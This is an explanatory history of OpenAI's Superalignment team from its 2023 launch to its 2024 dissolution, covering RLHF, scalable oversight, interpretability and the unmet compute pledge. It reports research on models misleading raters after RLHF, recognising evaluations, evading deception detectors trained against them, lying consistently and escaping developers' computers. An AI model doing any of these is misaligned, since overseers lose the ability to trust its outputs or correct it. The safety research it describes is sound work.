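# OpenAI's Superalignment team: launch, research plan and build-up, July to December 2023

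## The announcement of 5 July 2023

Superalignment was OpenAI's name for the research problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend, and for the team it set up in July 2023 to solve that problem within four years. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort. It shut the team down in May 2024, the month Leike left. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* described the causes as uncertain.

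According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), OpenAI's founders created it in 2015 because they worried that AI might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad ability at or above the human level, and then escape human control. They believed a nonprofit would handle that danger better than a commercial laboratory. OpenAI's leaders later came to think that the safest course was to release the technology early and widely, so that its flaws would show quickly.

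### Alignment and human feedback

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, including when nobody is checking. Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This takes a great deal of processing power ("compute"), mostly on specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or truthfully, so developers fine-tune it by training it further, on much less material, towards the behaviour they want.

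The main method of doing so in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the steps. First, people compare the language model's answers and pick the better ones. A second model, the reward model, then learns from these choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

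The comparisons usually come in pairs, and researchers commonly describe them with a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. If *r* is the score that the reward model gives an answer, then the chance that a rater prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ for a question *x* is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

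Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by two points is chosen about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth affects the scores only if raters notice errors and mark them down.

This worked very well for the models of the time. OpenAI used RLHF to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), the training took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. People preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model a hundred times its size.

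RLHF runs into trouble when raters cannot tell good work from bad. Leike, who had helped to develop the method, gave the example of computer code on the 80,000 Hours podcast in the summer of 2023. Raters who miss some of the bugs in a program train the model to avoid the bugs that people find, rather than all bugs. Either behaviour fits the training data equally well, so nobody can tell from the ratings which one the model has learned.

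Wen and colleagues later measured something close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They compared a model before and after RLHF on question answering and programming. After RLHF, raters approved of the model's output more, but it was not necessarily more correct, and they accepted substantially more wrong answers as right. In the question-answering task, they more often did so with complete confidence. A model trained with a more accurate reward misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the ordinary reward were the cause. The researchers could establish this because they knew the right answers, which nobody would if the system were much smarter than its raters.

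### The earlier alignment team

OpenAI already had an alignment team before July 2023. Leike said on the AI risk podcast AXRP, in the episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that it had two halves: "practical alignment", which worked on the company's most capable models, especially GPT-4, and "scalable alignment", which worked on problems that did not exist yet but would arise with stronger systems. Then ChatGPT became a big product, and making it pleasant and reliable took far more people than an alignment team had. The practical work spread to many other teams and, Leike estimated, came to occupy probably more than a hundred people. The scalable half became Superalignment. Leike said the new name was meant to stress the focus on superintelligence, and that he did not consider the other work less important.

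Much of the thinking also dated from August 2022, when Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out the earlier team's approach for OpenAI. They called RLHF's reliance on human judgement a "fundamental limitation" and did not expect the method to be sufficient for AGI. They wanted to train AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and eventually to do alignment research. They also acknowledged that OpenAI was investing too little in robustness (how models behave under unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside them). The 2023 plan included both. The larger changes were a deadline, a share of the company's compute, the chief scientist's time and a harder target, superintelligence instead of AGI.

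### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) is a short blog post by Leike and Sutskever, and in part a job advertisement. They wrote that superintelligence could help solve many of the world's most important problems, but could also lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". It seemed far off, but they believed it "could arrive this decade", though they offered no evidence for that date. In a footnote, they explained that they had chosen the word "superintelligence" over "AGI" to mark a much higher level of capability. They were very unsure how fast the technology would develop, so they preferred to aim at the more difficult target.

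The admission that drew most attention concerned how to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI, which OpenAI thought might exist within seven years, and keep it from going rogue. "Currently, we don't have a solution," they wrote. They gave the same reason that Leike gave for code. RLHF and similar techniques rely on people's ability to supervise AI, but people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so the techniques "will not scale to superintelligence".

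In the second footnote, Leike and Sutskever wrote that other assumptions might also fail, including that models generalise well once deployed and that they cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. The assumption about supervision looks weaker now than it did then. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports early signs that Claude models recognise when they are being evaluated. Leike judged the effect on the measured results to be fairly minor, and recognising an evaluation is still some way short of undermining training.

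OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for the problem of superintelligence alignment. The words "to date" limited the pledge to computing power secured by July 2023. The company aimed to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" by building an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as able as a human researcher that would take over most of the work. Leike and Sutskever called the goal incredibly ambitious and said that success was not guaranteed. They were optimistic because early experiments were promising, ways of measuring progress had improved, and researchers could study many of the problems in existing models.

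On AXRP, Leike described the team's goal as the technical problem of aligning one AI system with one set of human values. He treated whose values those should be and how society should choose them as separate questions that also needed answers. Other people at OpenAI continued to work on misuse, disinformation, bias and the safety of ChatGPT.

In the announcement's third footnote, Leike and Sutskever wrote that success would require both a working solution and a case for it that could "convince the machine learning and safety community". By this standard, OpenAI could not declare success by itself. Leike defended the standard on the podcast AXRP, saying that people easily convince themselves of whatever they have an incentive to believe. He wanted independent assessors because his team, as part of OpenAI, was poorly placed to audit OpenAI's systems.

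The footnote's test is demanding but vague. It names no judges and sets no threshold, and Leike acknowledged that the community in question disagreed widely about how hard the problem was. This vagueness hardly affects the verdict in 2026, though. In January Leike, by then at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem. In September OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

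### The four-year deadline

A listener of 80,000 Hours asked Leike whether four years was roughly when he expected AGI. Leike did not give a date. He said that nobody knew how much time there was and that four years was a middle ground, ambitious but in his view still achievable. On AXRP he added that the work had to be finished early enough to be useful even if AI progressed very fast. In his posts on launch day he wrote that he would rather see alignment solved too soon than too late.

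Working backwards from mid-2027, he gave two intermediate dates. By mid-2026, the team would want to be mostly done with the automated alignment researcher, leaving the last year to put it to work on superintelligence. By mid-2025, halfway through the announced period, it would want to know which techniques could align that researcher and be confident that using them would produce a system the team could trust. After that, the remaining work should be overwhelmingly engineering rather than science.

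The plan depended on models good enough to do research. The team had tried GPT-4 on alignment work and found it not very useful. If models improved slowly, Leike said, the project would take longer "for the best reasons", because the danger would also be further away. If they improved faster than expected, the plan would have to change.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Leike what would happen if capable models arrived on time and the alignment research did not. "We have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal," Leike answered. He said the next step would depend on the state of the world, and that perhaps there would be some way to gain time or perhaps the whole approach would need to change. He conceded that this was "a pretty high-level answer". He was more specific about the situation he feared, in which a company has a system that is probably aligned, some experts remain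 worried, their tests are inconclusive, and each week of delay costs a fortune. His remedy was better measurement. That would not help much if the results were bad and the pressure to release stayed the same, and he made no commitment about what would happen in that case.

AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about alignment, asked Leike on Twitter how the team would know that it was falling behind. Leike replied that the team would measure progress on the separate parts of its research, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and watch how quickly the technology developed. Of these, the GPT-5 test is doubtful, because success with a model whose answers people can still check is little evidence of success with one whose answers they cannot. OpenAI founded the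 team because of that difference.

OpenAI dissolved the team before either intermediate date. Researchers elsewhere have made some progress toward its goal. In January 2026 Leike wrote that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". He said Claude already wrote almost all of the research code for Anthropic's alignment work and read most of the transcripts, but he also reported little progress on hard tasks without a clear measure of success. When Anthropic researchers tested automated alignment research later that year, they chose failures such as deception and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules), partly because public benchmarks existed to score the results. This progress is well short of Leike's goal, which was to have mostly finished, by mid-2026, an automated researcher to which people could hand over nearly everything.

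### First reactions

The announcement came amid concern about the risks of AI. Reuters reported in *ChatGPT-maker says doubling down on preventing AI from 'going rogue'* (2023) that a group of AI industry leaders and experts had called that spring for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that 61% of Americans in a May poll had said AI could threaten civilisation.

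Much of the praise from people already worried about superintelligence was for OpenAI's commitment, while many of their doubts concerned its plan. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower" and strongly approved of how OpenAI framed the problem, especially its plain statement that current methods will not scale. He remained deeply sceptical of using AI to align AI, and felt the announcement lacked any account of what OpenAI would do if the effort failed. Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate, told Reuters that alignment had to come before human-level AI. Leike, who was trying to recruit machine learning researchers from outside the safety field, said they were excited by the research problems but had doubts about how soon anyone could automate research.

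Others objected to the focus on superintelligence itself. Capelouto (2023), in *What experts make of OpenAI’s efforts to tackle ‘superintelligence’*, reported the view of Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, that talk of future superintelligence distracts from the need to regulate existing AI. OpenAI had partly anticipated this complaint by listing its work on present harms, but those company projects did not address the call for regulation.

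The most direct challenge came from the entrepreneur Liron Shapira, who accepted OpenAI's fears but rejected its conclusion. Later in July The Information, a technology news site, ran his opinion piece, headlined "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead". Shapira noted that one member of the new team had called it the "notkilleveryoneism" team. If that is the team's job and no method for doing it exists, stopping development is an obvious alternative to hiring. The announcement did not commit OpenAI to waiting for the team's results before training stronger models. Three years later Pachocki, who now holds the post that Sutskever held in 2023, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards.

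## The plan to automate alignment research

Leike did not expect his team to work out by itself how to align a superintelligence, and he told 80,000 Hours that people alive today might not even be able to. The team planned to start with the easier problem of aligning an automated alignment researcher roughly as smart as the people working on it.

People would first align a roughly human-level model well enough to trust its research. Many copies of it would then look for ways to align the next, somewhat more capable model. People would check the proposals, train the new model with the methods they judged sound, and test it. If it passed, it would take over the research and work on aligning its own successor, and so on up to superintelligence. Leike argued that a trustworthy system as smart as the smartest humans could align the next generation if those humans could, and that if they couldn't,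 no plan led by humans would succeed.

In a reply to Mowshowitz, Leike compared this to the first compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a machine can run. Programmers write a minimal compiler directly in machine code and use it to build the next version, because writing a modern one that way would be absurd.

### Why 99% was not enough

Leike pictured AI taking over one kind of task after another, while people concentrated on whatever remained. He said on AXRP that he would want to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. Suppose that human time is the bottleneck and that AI does a share *a* of the work without using any of it. Each project then needs only 1 − *a* as much human time as before, so the same people can complete more projects by a factor of

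$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

Automating 90% of the work gives 10 times the output, 99% gives 100 times and 99.9% gives 1,000 times. Going from 99% to 99.9% automates only another 0.9% of the work but multiplies output by ten.

The formula leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. If checking a task takes a fraction *c* of the time needed to do it by hand, the factor falls to 1/((1 − *a*) + *ac*). With 99.9% automation and checks that take 1% of the original time, output rises about 91 times instead of 1,000. Fast and reliable checking therefore matters as much as automation, and most of the team's research concerned checking.

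Leike divided alignment research into ordinary machine learning work, such as writing and running experiments, and questions specific to alignment, such as which experiment would most improve human oversight. He expected the wider field to automate the ordinary work. His team's job was to make sure that a model capable of alignment research could be trusted once it existed, because such a model could steer people towards methods that give AI systems more power. The team would not build the model or try to make it arrive sooner.

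Filan doubted that anyone could automate 99.9% of alignment research without giving the system long-term goals. Leike wanted to divide the work into small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper. Filan objected that even this requires understanding the project's larger aim. Leike proposed putting that aim in the model's instructions and having people judge each suggestion immediately, instead of rewarding the model years later for how the project turned out. He accepted that a model trained this way might be less capable. Researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax", and he thought his team could accept a large one because its automated researcher did not have to compete with other companies' products.

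### Training and validation

An aligned model and a model that only pretends to be aligned will behave identically while people are watching. Leike therefore separated training methods, which make a model more aligned, from validation methods, which estimate whether the training worked. Developers must not train on the validation tests, because a model can learn to pass a test without acquiring the property being tested. For example, if they penalise every sign of deception that an interpretability tool detects, they may get a model that deceives in ways the tool misses.

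Mowshowitz raised this problem for automated detectors in general. Even developers who never train on a test will select for models that evade it if they keep discarding those that fail. Leike replied that the damage depends on how much information leaks. A team that submits one model a week and is told only "pass" or "fail" learns at most one bit a week. When a model fails, he wanted the team to find the cause in the training process. This slows the leak, but a test still loses some of its value each time developers act on the result.

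OpenAI's announcement listed five research areas. The team planned to use scalable oversight and generalization to provide the training signal, robustness and automated interpretability to validate the model, and adversarial testing to check the whole process. In a comment on the announcement, Leike guessed that the plan would rely heavily on scalable oversight.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge AI work that is too hard for them to judge alone. In the simplest version, a critique model reads another model's answer and describes what is wrong with it. Someone who would never have found a bug can often confirm it once a critique describes it, and can ignore critiques that make no sense. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reported that critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries. The result was encouraging,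 but it did not test the case that worried OpenAI, because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. In a more ambitious version, recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to train a better system, which can then help them evaluate harder work.

Researchers can test whether such help works by planting flaws. They make an answer worse in a way that is hard to notice, then show evaluators either the original or the flawed version at random. They compare how often evaluators find the flaw with and without AI help. This works even when no expert knows the perfect answer, because the researchers know what they changed.

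The evaluators may still miss problems that the model could have reported. To estimate how many, researchers train a copy of the model as a discriminator, which only has to tell sound answers from flawed ones, and ask another copy to write critiques. The difference between their success rates is the discriminator-critique gap. Suppose that researchers plant flaws in 100 programs. The discriminator detects 90 of them, but the critiques name only 60. The gap is 30 percentage points, and in at least 30 programs the model had picked up signs of a problem that its critiques left out. (This assumes that the discriminator rarely flags sound programs, since one that flagged everything would detect all 100.)

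Leike trusted the discriminator as a benchmark because training can adjust every part of it, so it can use information from anywhere in the network. If a single neuron out of a million carried the information, about 20 well-chosen examples could in principle identify that neuron, though he stressed that real networks do not store knowledge so neatly.

In a December 2022 blog post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called the measured gap surprisingly small. OpenAI had since struggled to produce a clear case of the problem, even with code prepared for the purpose. But the gap did not shrink in larger models, which worried him. The measurements were also rough. On simple tasks such as addition, critiques did better than the discriminator, partly because humans checked whether each critique was valid, while the discriminator had no such help. Even a gap of zero would not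 rule out flaws that both copies miss.

### Generalization and robustness

Oversight with AI assistance extends what people can check, but they will still not check everything. Researchers study generalization to learn how a model trained on tasks that people can supervise will behave on harder tasks that they cannot.

In his 2022 post, Leike wanted to avoid relying on generalization, which he called "flying blind", and to give every task some chance of human review. By the summer of 2023 he thought that researchers might understand generalization well enough to use it. But he could not explain why some training generalized and some did not. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT almost entirely on English examples, yet it followed instructions in German, sometimes replying in English. ChatGPT, trained to refuse to help with crimes, would often help if the user presented the request as role-play.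 The team studied this question experimentally in its main paper of 2023.

To improve robustness, OpenAI planned to use software to search for inputs that make a model misbehave before users found them. One measure of progress is how much time and effort a tester needs to cause a failure. Mowshowitz expected automated testers to become superhuman at finding problems that resemble past ones but to remain worse than people at noticing new kinds. Leike replied that AI should at least be good at detecting problems that its developers had trained it to plant. That is plausible, but it does not answer Mowshowitz's objection, because planted problems are a known kind.

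### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

The most concrete work on automated interpretability came two months before the team launched. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. A neuron is a small unit of the network that produces a number, called its activation, for each piece of text.

The procedure has three steps. GPT-4 receives passages of text and a neuron's activations on them, and writes a short explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4 then uses only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron will activate on a text. Finally, the program compares the predictions with the real activations to score the explanation.

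OpenAI ran this method on all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, meaning that, according to GPT-4, they accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activations. Most of the neurons with high-scoring explanations were not very interesting. GPT-4 also did worse than human explainers, and the method worked less well on larger models, which OpenAI most needed to understand. Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations.

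The method itself also had limits. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which no short explanation can cover, and a high score shows only a correlation. The researchers found a neuron that responded to text about Canada, but Leike said they would have to add and remove references to Canada, and also try similar subjects, to establish that Canada was the cause. The study showed that AI can inspect every part of a network, but not yet nearly well enough to detect dishonesty. Leike thought interpretability was neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, but that it would be crazy not to try, since researchers can measure and change every value in an artificial network.

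### Deliberately misaligned models

If all these checks find nothing wrong with a model, either the model is fine or the checks do not work. Adversarial testing is meant to tell these cases apart. Researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal and then test whether their other methods detect it. The goal can be harmless, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase or running a command that does nothing. Leike compared this to testing a building's security by hiring someone to get inside and shake your hand.

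He also wanted to know how much help a model needs to become a consistent liar. If researchers have to guide it at every step, that is somewhat reassuring about ordinary models. Mowshowitz thought such tests targeted the wrong threat, because the misalignments that matter are those nobody trained for, in systems smarter than their supervisors. Researchers therefore learn more from missing a planted deception than from detecting one, because a miss proves that their methods have a blind spot, while a detection shows only that they can find deception of that kind.

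### Objections to the plan

Critics also questioned whether an AI could be capable enough to do alignment research without being dangerous. Filan said that a good alignment researcher must be creative, plan ahead and understand misalignment deeply, and that an AI with this combination of abilities sounds dangerous. Mowshowitz doubted that developers could hit the narrow range between a system too weak to help and one too strong to control. Leike answered that models had moved fairly slowly through the range of human ability, with GPT-4 perhaps at the level of a well-read undergraduate. He expected a period when models would be very useful but not yet too dangerous, and wanted to measure abilities such as lying consistently and escaping from the developer's computers. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, asked what would happen if models learned to escape before they learned to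 help with alignment. Leike was optimistic that they would learn to help first, but said he was very uncertain. If he was wrong, developers would learn this from the measurements, but they would still not have an aligned model.

Mowshowitz also likened the chain of models to a game of telephone, in which errors accumulate as each system aligns the next. Leike replied that a model would pass on ideas, and people could use the good ones to train a new model without copying the old one's faults. This is a good answer as long as people can tell which ideas are good, but in later generations they would depend increasingly on AI to help them do so.

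Another worry was that a system able to do alignment research could also speed up AI development in general. Leike said that companies would automate machine learning research anyway, and that if both fields gained equally, alignment would benefit more because it had fewer people. This holds if each field gains the same number of AI workers. If there were 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 people making AI more capable, adding 10,000 AI workers to each group would take alignment from a tenth of the other group's size to near parity. But if AI made everyone 100 times as productive, the ratio would stay at one to ten. Leike hoped that companies would move computing power to alignment when it fell behind, which would be easier than moving people. Mowshowitz replied that a company would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe and so has too little incentive to do this. He saw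 the claim that automation was coming anyway as a reason for pessimism.

Filan asked whether human feedback, which can reward answers that merely sound right, might also produce critiques that merely sound right. People using those critiques would then train the next critic to be even more convincing. Leike called this "a really important, valid concern". He proposed to test for it with deceptive models and planted flaws, and argued that people could verify why an answer with a planted flaw was worse. Filan noted that this still relied on human judgement, and Leike withdrew his description of the planted flaws as "ground truth".

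Much of the plan depends on the claim that judging work is easier than producing it. Leike's examples included smartphones, which are far easier to compare than to build, and mathematical puzzles that are hard to solve but quick to check. He also cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Mowshowitz called that figure "pretty terrible". Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, which makes 77% less impressive than it looks.

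Leike himself listed exceptions, where checking work is harder than producing it. Writing your own signature, for example, is easier than detecting a forgery of it. If an AI may have hidden a trap in a program that is too risky to run, rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding the trap. Mowshowitz argued that such cases are decisive, because deception is most likely where checking is hardest. Leike proposed rejecting any work that the AI could not support with evidence people could follow, even if this meant losing some correct answers. He also pointed out that if nobody can evaluate alignment research, human researchers have the same problem, because someone who found the solution could not convince anyone else. This shows that progress needs evaluation, but not that people can evaluate the work of a system that may be trying to mislead them.

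### Automated research in 2026

Leike was right that others would pursue automated research. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". According to Fortune (2026), this means a system that does research tasks under human direction, and the company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could set its own questions and run experiments with less supervision. Fortune also described the same disagreement as in 2023, in which some people hope such systems will produce a breakthrough in alignment and many safety experts fear the acceleration.

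The best evidence for Leike's side comes from Anthropic. In August 2026, its *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported that Claude agents had reduced all ten of the failures they worked on. On deception, they closed 85% of the measured safety gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison included 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. The agents' best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In the related *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Leike co-wrote, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that outperformed people at training a strong model with a weaker one's supervision.

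The agents in the August study could try an idea, see a score and try again, but choosing which problems to work on offers no such quick score. In his 2022 post, Leike wrote that choosing better projects could by itself make alignment work much more effective. He also wrote that choosing projects was probably the part of the work he would least like to entrust to models whose alignment was in doubt.

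## Staff, computing power and grants

In the summer of 2023, Leike told AXRP that the Superalignment team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year. He doubted that it would grow past 100 within the four years. If the plan worked, the team would not need to, because he expected AI to supply "millions of virtual people", and OpenAI could get more of them by buying more chips.

### Hiring

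In his 80,000 Hours interview, Leike said he expected to hire at least ten research engineers, research scientists and research managers before the end of the year. OpenAI did not distinguish sharply between engineers and scientists, and expected both to write code and run their own experiments. Scientists would spend more time deciding which experiments were worth running, while engineers would spend more time building the software and getting large training runs on GPT-4 to work. In practice, most people moved between the two, depending on how clear a project's next steps were.

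Managers had to turn a vague aim, such as understanding one type of generalization, into milestones and tasks. Leike feared that research and management skills might be negatively correlated, so he was willing to split the job between a manager and a technical lead.

Applicants needed neither a PhD nor any experience of alignment. Leike thought inexperience might even help, because newcomers would see the problems afresh. So few people had worked on alignment that most of his recruits had to come from elsewhere. He recalled that perhaps three to five people had been working on RLHF two years earlier. He wanted people who were very good at machine learning and programming, and believed they could learn the rest on the job. A suitable candidate might be an engineer at a technology company, or a scientist from a different field who had spent six months rebuilding the systems described in machine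 learning papers. He advised against starting a PhD first, saying, "I don't know if you'll have that much time."

Wiblin asked Leike what he would say to people who feared that joining would speed up dangerous AI. Leike would not rule this out, because he thought some of the biggest advances in alignment would also make models more capable. But he said one more person would make a difference in alignment and hardly any in capabilities, where so many people already worked. This is a good reason to choose alignment work over capabilities work, but not a reason to do it at OpenAI in particular. Leike also recommended Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several university groups to people who could not join his team.

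Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, where he worked on RLHF and recursive reward modelling. One of his researchers, Collin Burns, led a recently formed group on generalization, which later produced the team's main paper of the year. Sutskever also kept raising the subject of generalization. According to Filan, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that Sutskever repeatedly asked him to define love and goodness in terms of complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems require.

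In more practical terms, Leike said that GPT-4 could already argue a moral case from several philosophical positions, so it had some grasp of what people mean by morality. Sutskever wanted to know how to "summon" that understanding from a model, so that developers could use it as a training signal or get the model to care about it. Leike expected the team to try exploratory projects of this kind.

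### What the 20% meant

On both podcasts, Leike said that the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" included everything it could already use in July 2023 and everything it had ordered. He told AXRP that the company wanted a share large enough to show it was serious, but that a much larger one would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could commit that much and still train frontier models. He called the commitment the largest single investment in alignment so far and thought it might exceed all the others combined.

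OpenAI pledged a share of a fixed amount of compute, which was narrower than the "over 20% of their computational resources" that Wiblin described when introducing his interview with Leike. Leike told him that the compute was for the alignment problem and not necessarily for the Superalignment team. For instance, his team might develop a method, and another team that was better at large-scale work might then use much of the compute to run it.

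Nor did OpenAI explain how it would spread the compute over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, quoted a source who said the team never learned how to calculate its share. The promise could have meant 20% each year or 5% each year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. Suppose that the compute secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The three schedules would then look like this:

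| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Reserving a fifth of the chips for the whole period provides four times as much compute as taking a fifth of one year's output and spreading it over the same period. By the time OpenAI closed the team, after about ten months, researchers would have received about 17 units at 20% a year, about 4 at 5% a year, or fewer than 2 if most of the compute was scheduled for the end of the period.

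Whatever the schedule, the pledge would shrink relative to the company as OpenAI bought more chips. If alignment research receives a fraction *p* of the July 2023 compute each year, and the company's total grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years its share of the total is

$$s_t = \frac{p}{g^t}$$

If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, for example, a fixed 20 units a year for alignment would be 20% of the total in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth. Over the four years, alignment would get 80 of the company's 1,500 units, or about 5%. If it got 5 units a year instead, its share would be little more than 1%.

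A sceptical listener of 80,000 Hours asked whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than its investment in alignment. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with other spending on alignment, and that by this measure it was a big step up, "not just like a 3x, but a lot more than that".

His comparison shows whether alignment researchers could do more than before, but not whether they could keep up. That mattered for his plan because he hoped companies would shift compute to alignment if it fell behind. He was confident that OpenAI would provide more compute if the team had a good plan for using it. He said "we've mostly won" if all the problem required was asking for more chips.

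### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn's questions. One source said the team still did some research, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

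Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about this clause and the company had never enforced it.

A lower and more precise figure came two years later, in Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's long investigation of Altman, published in April 2026 (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its actual resources at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. If so, 1% to 2% of OpenAI's chips would have done less than 1%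 to 2% of its computing work.

Farrow and Marantz valued the original pledge at potentially more than a billion dollars. They reported that Altman had talked about endowing a prize for alignment research, but in the spring of 2023 began to argue for a team inside OpenAI instead. In 2023 Leike cited the pledge as evidence that OpenAI was serious, pointing out that nobody had forced the company to make it. He later told Farrow and Marantz that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". Retaining safety-minded staff would have been a reason to make the pledge whether or not OpenAI could fulfil it.

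The two investigations agree, though some of the same people may have spoken to both. Their figures rule out 20% a year. Comparing them with 5% a year is harder, because the 1% to 2% is a share of the company's compute, while the pledge was a share of the July 2023 amount. The team could have been receiving the equivalent of 5% only if OpenAI's total compute had since grown to 2.5 to 5 times its July 2023 level. A schedule with most of the compute in the fourth year would easily fit the figures. Chips still on order in July 2023 would also have given OpenAI an innocent reason to start slowly.

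OpenAI could have offered either explanation, or argued that alignment work in other teams counted towards the total. It did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In its response to Farrow and Marantz, it disputed the researchers' belief that it was reserving better hardware for work that made money. Farrow and Marantz reported that Leike had complained to Murati about the shortage, and that she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If they reported her answer correctly, it is the strongest evidence against the more generous readings of the pledge, because an executive who thought OpenAI was meeting its commitment through other teams, or would meet it later, would have had no reason to call it unrealistic.

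### The board crisis and the end of the team

In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Altman, and the board chose him to deliver the news. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and left the board. He remained an employee until May 2024 but never came back to work, according to Kahn. Some press reports said he was leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to the team's work.

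He was also, they said, the only member of the team with enough influence inside the company to argue successfully for its compute. That influence rested on his relationship with Altman, which was already failing when the team began. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk that went to trial in 2026, Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had spent about a year collecting evidence to show the board what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying".

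Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute worsened after the crisis. This fits Leike's statement, when he resigned, that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true if the team began with too little compute and then found it even harder to get more. If the shortage did exist from the start, the crisis was not its original cause, which Murati's reported remark also suggests.

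Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was dissolving the team and moving them to other parts of the company. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and said that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. Kahn took their reply to mean that OpenAI would do much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future models safe, which had been the team's job.

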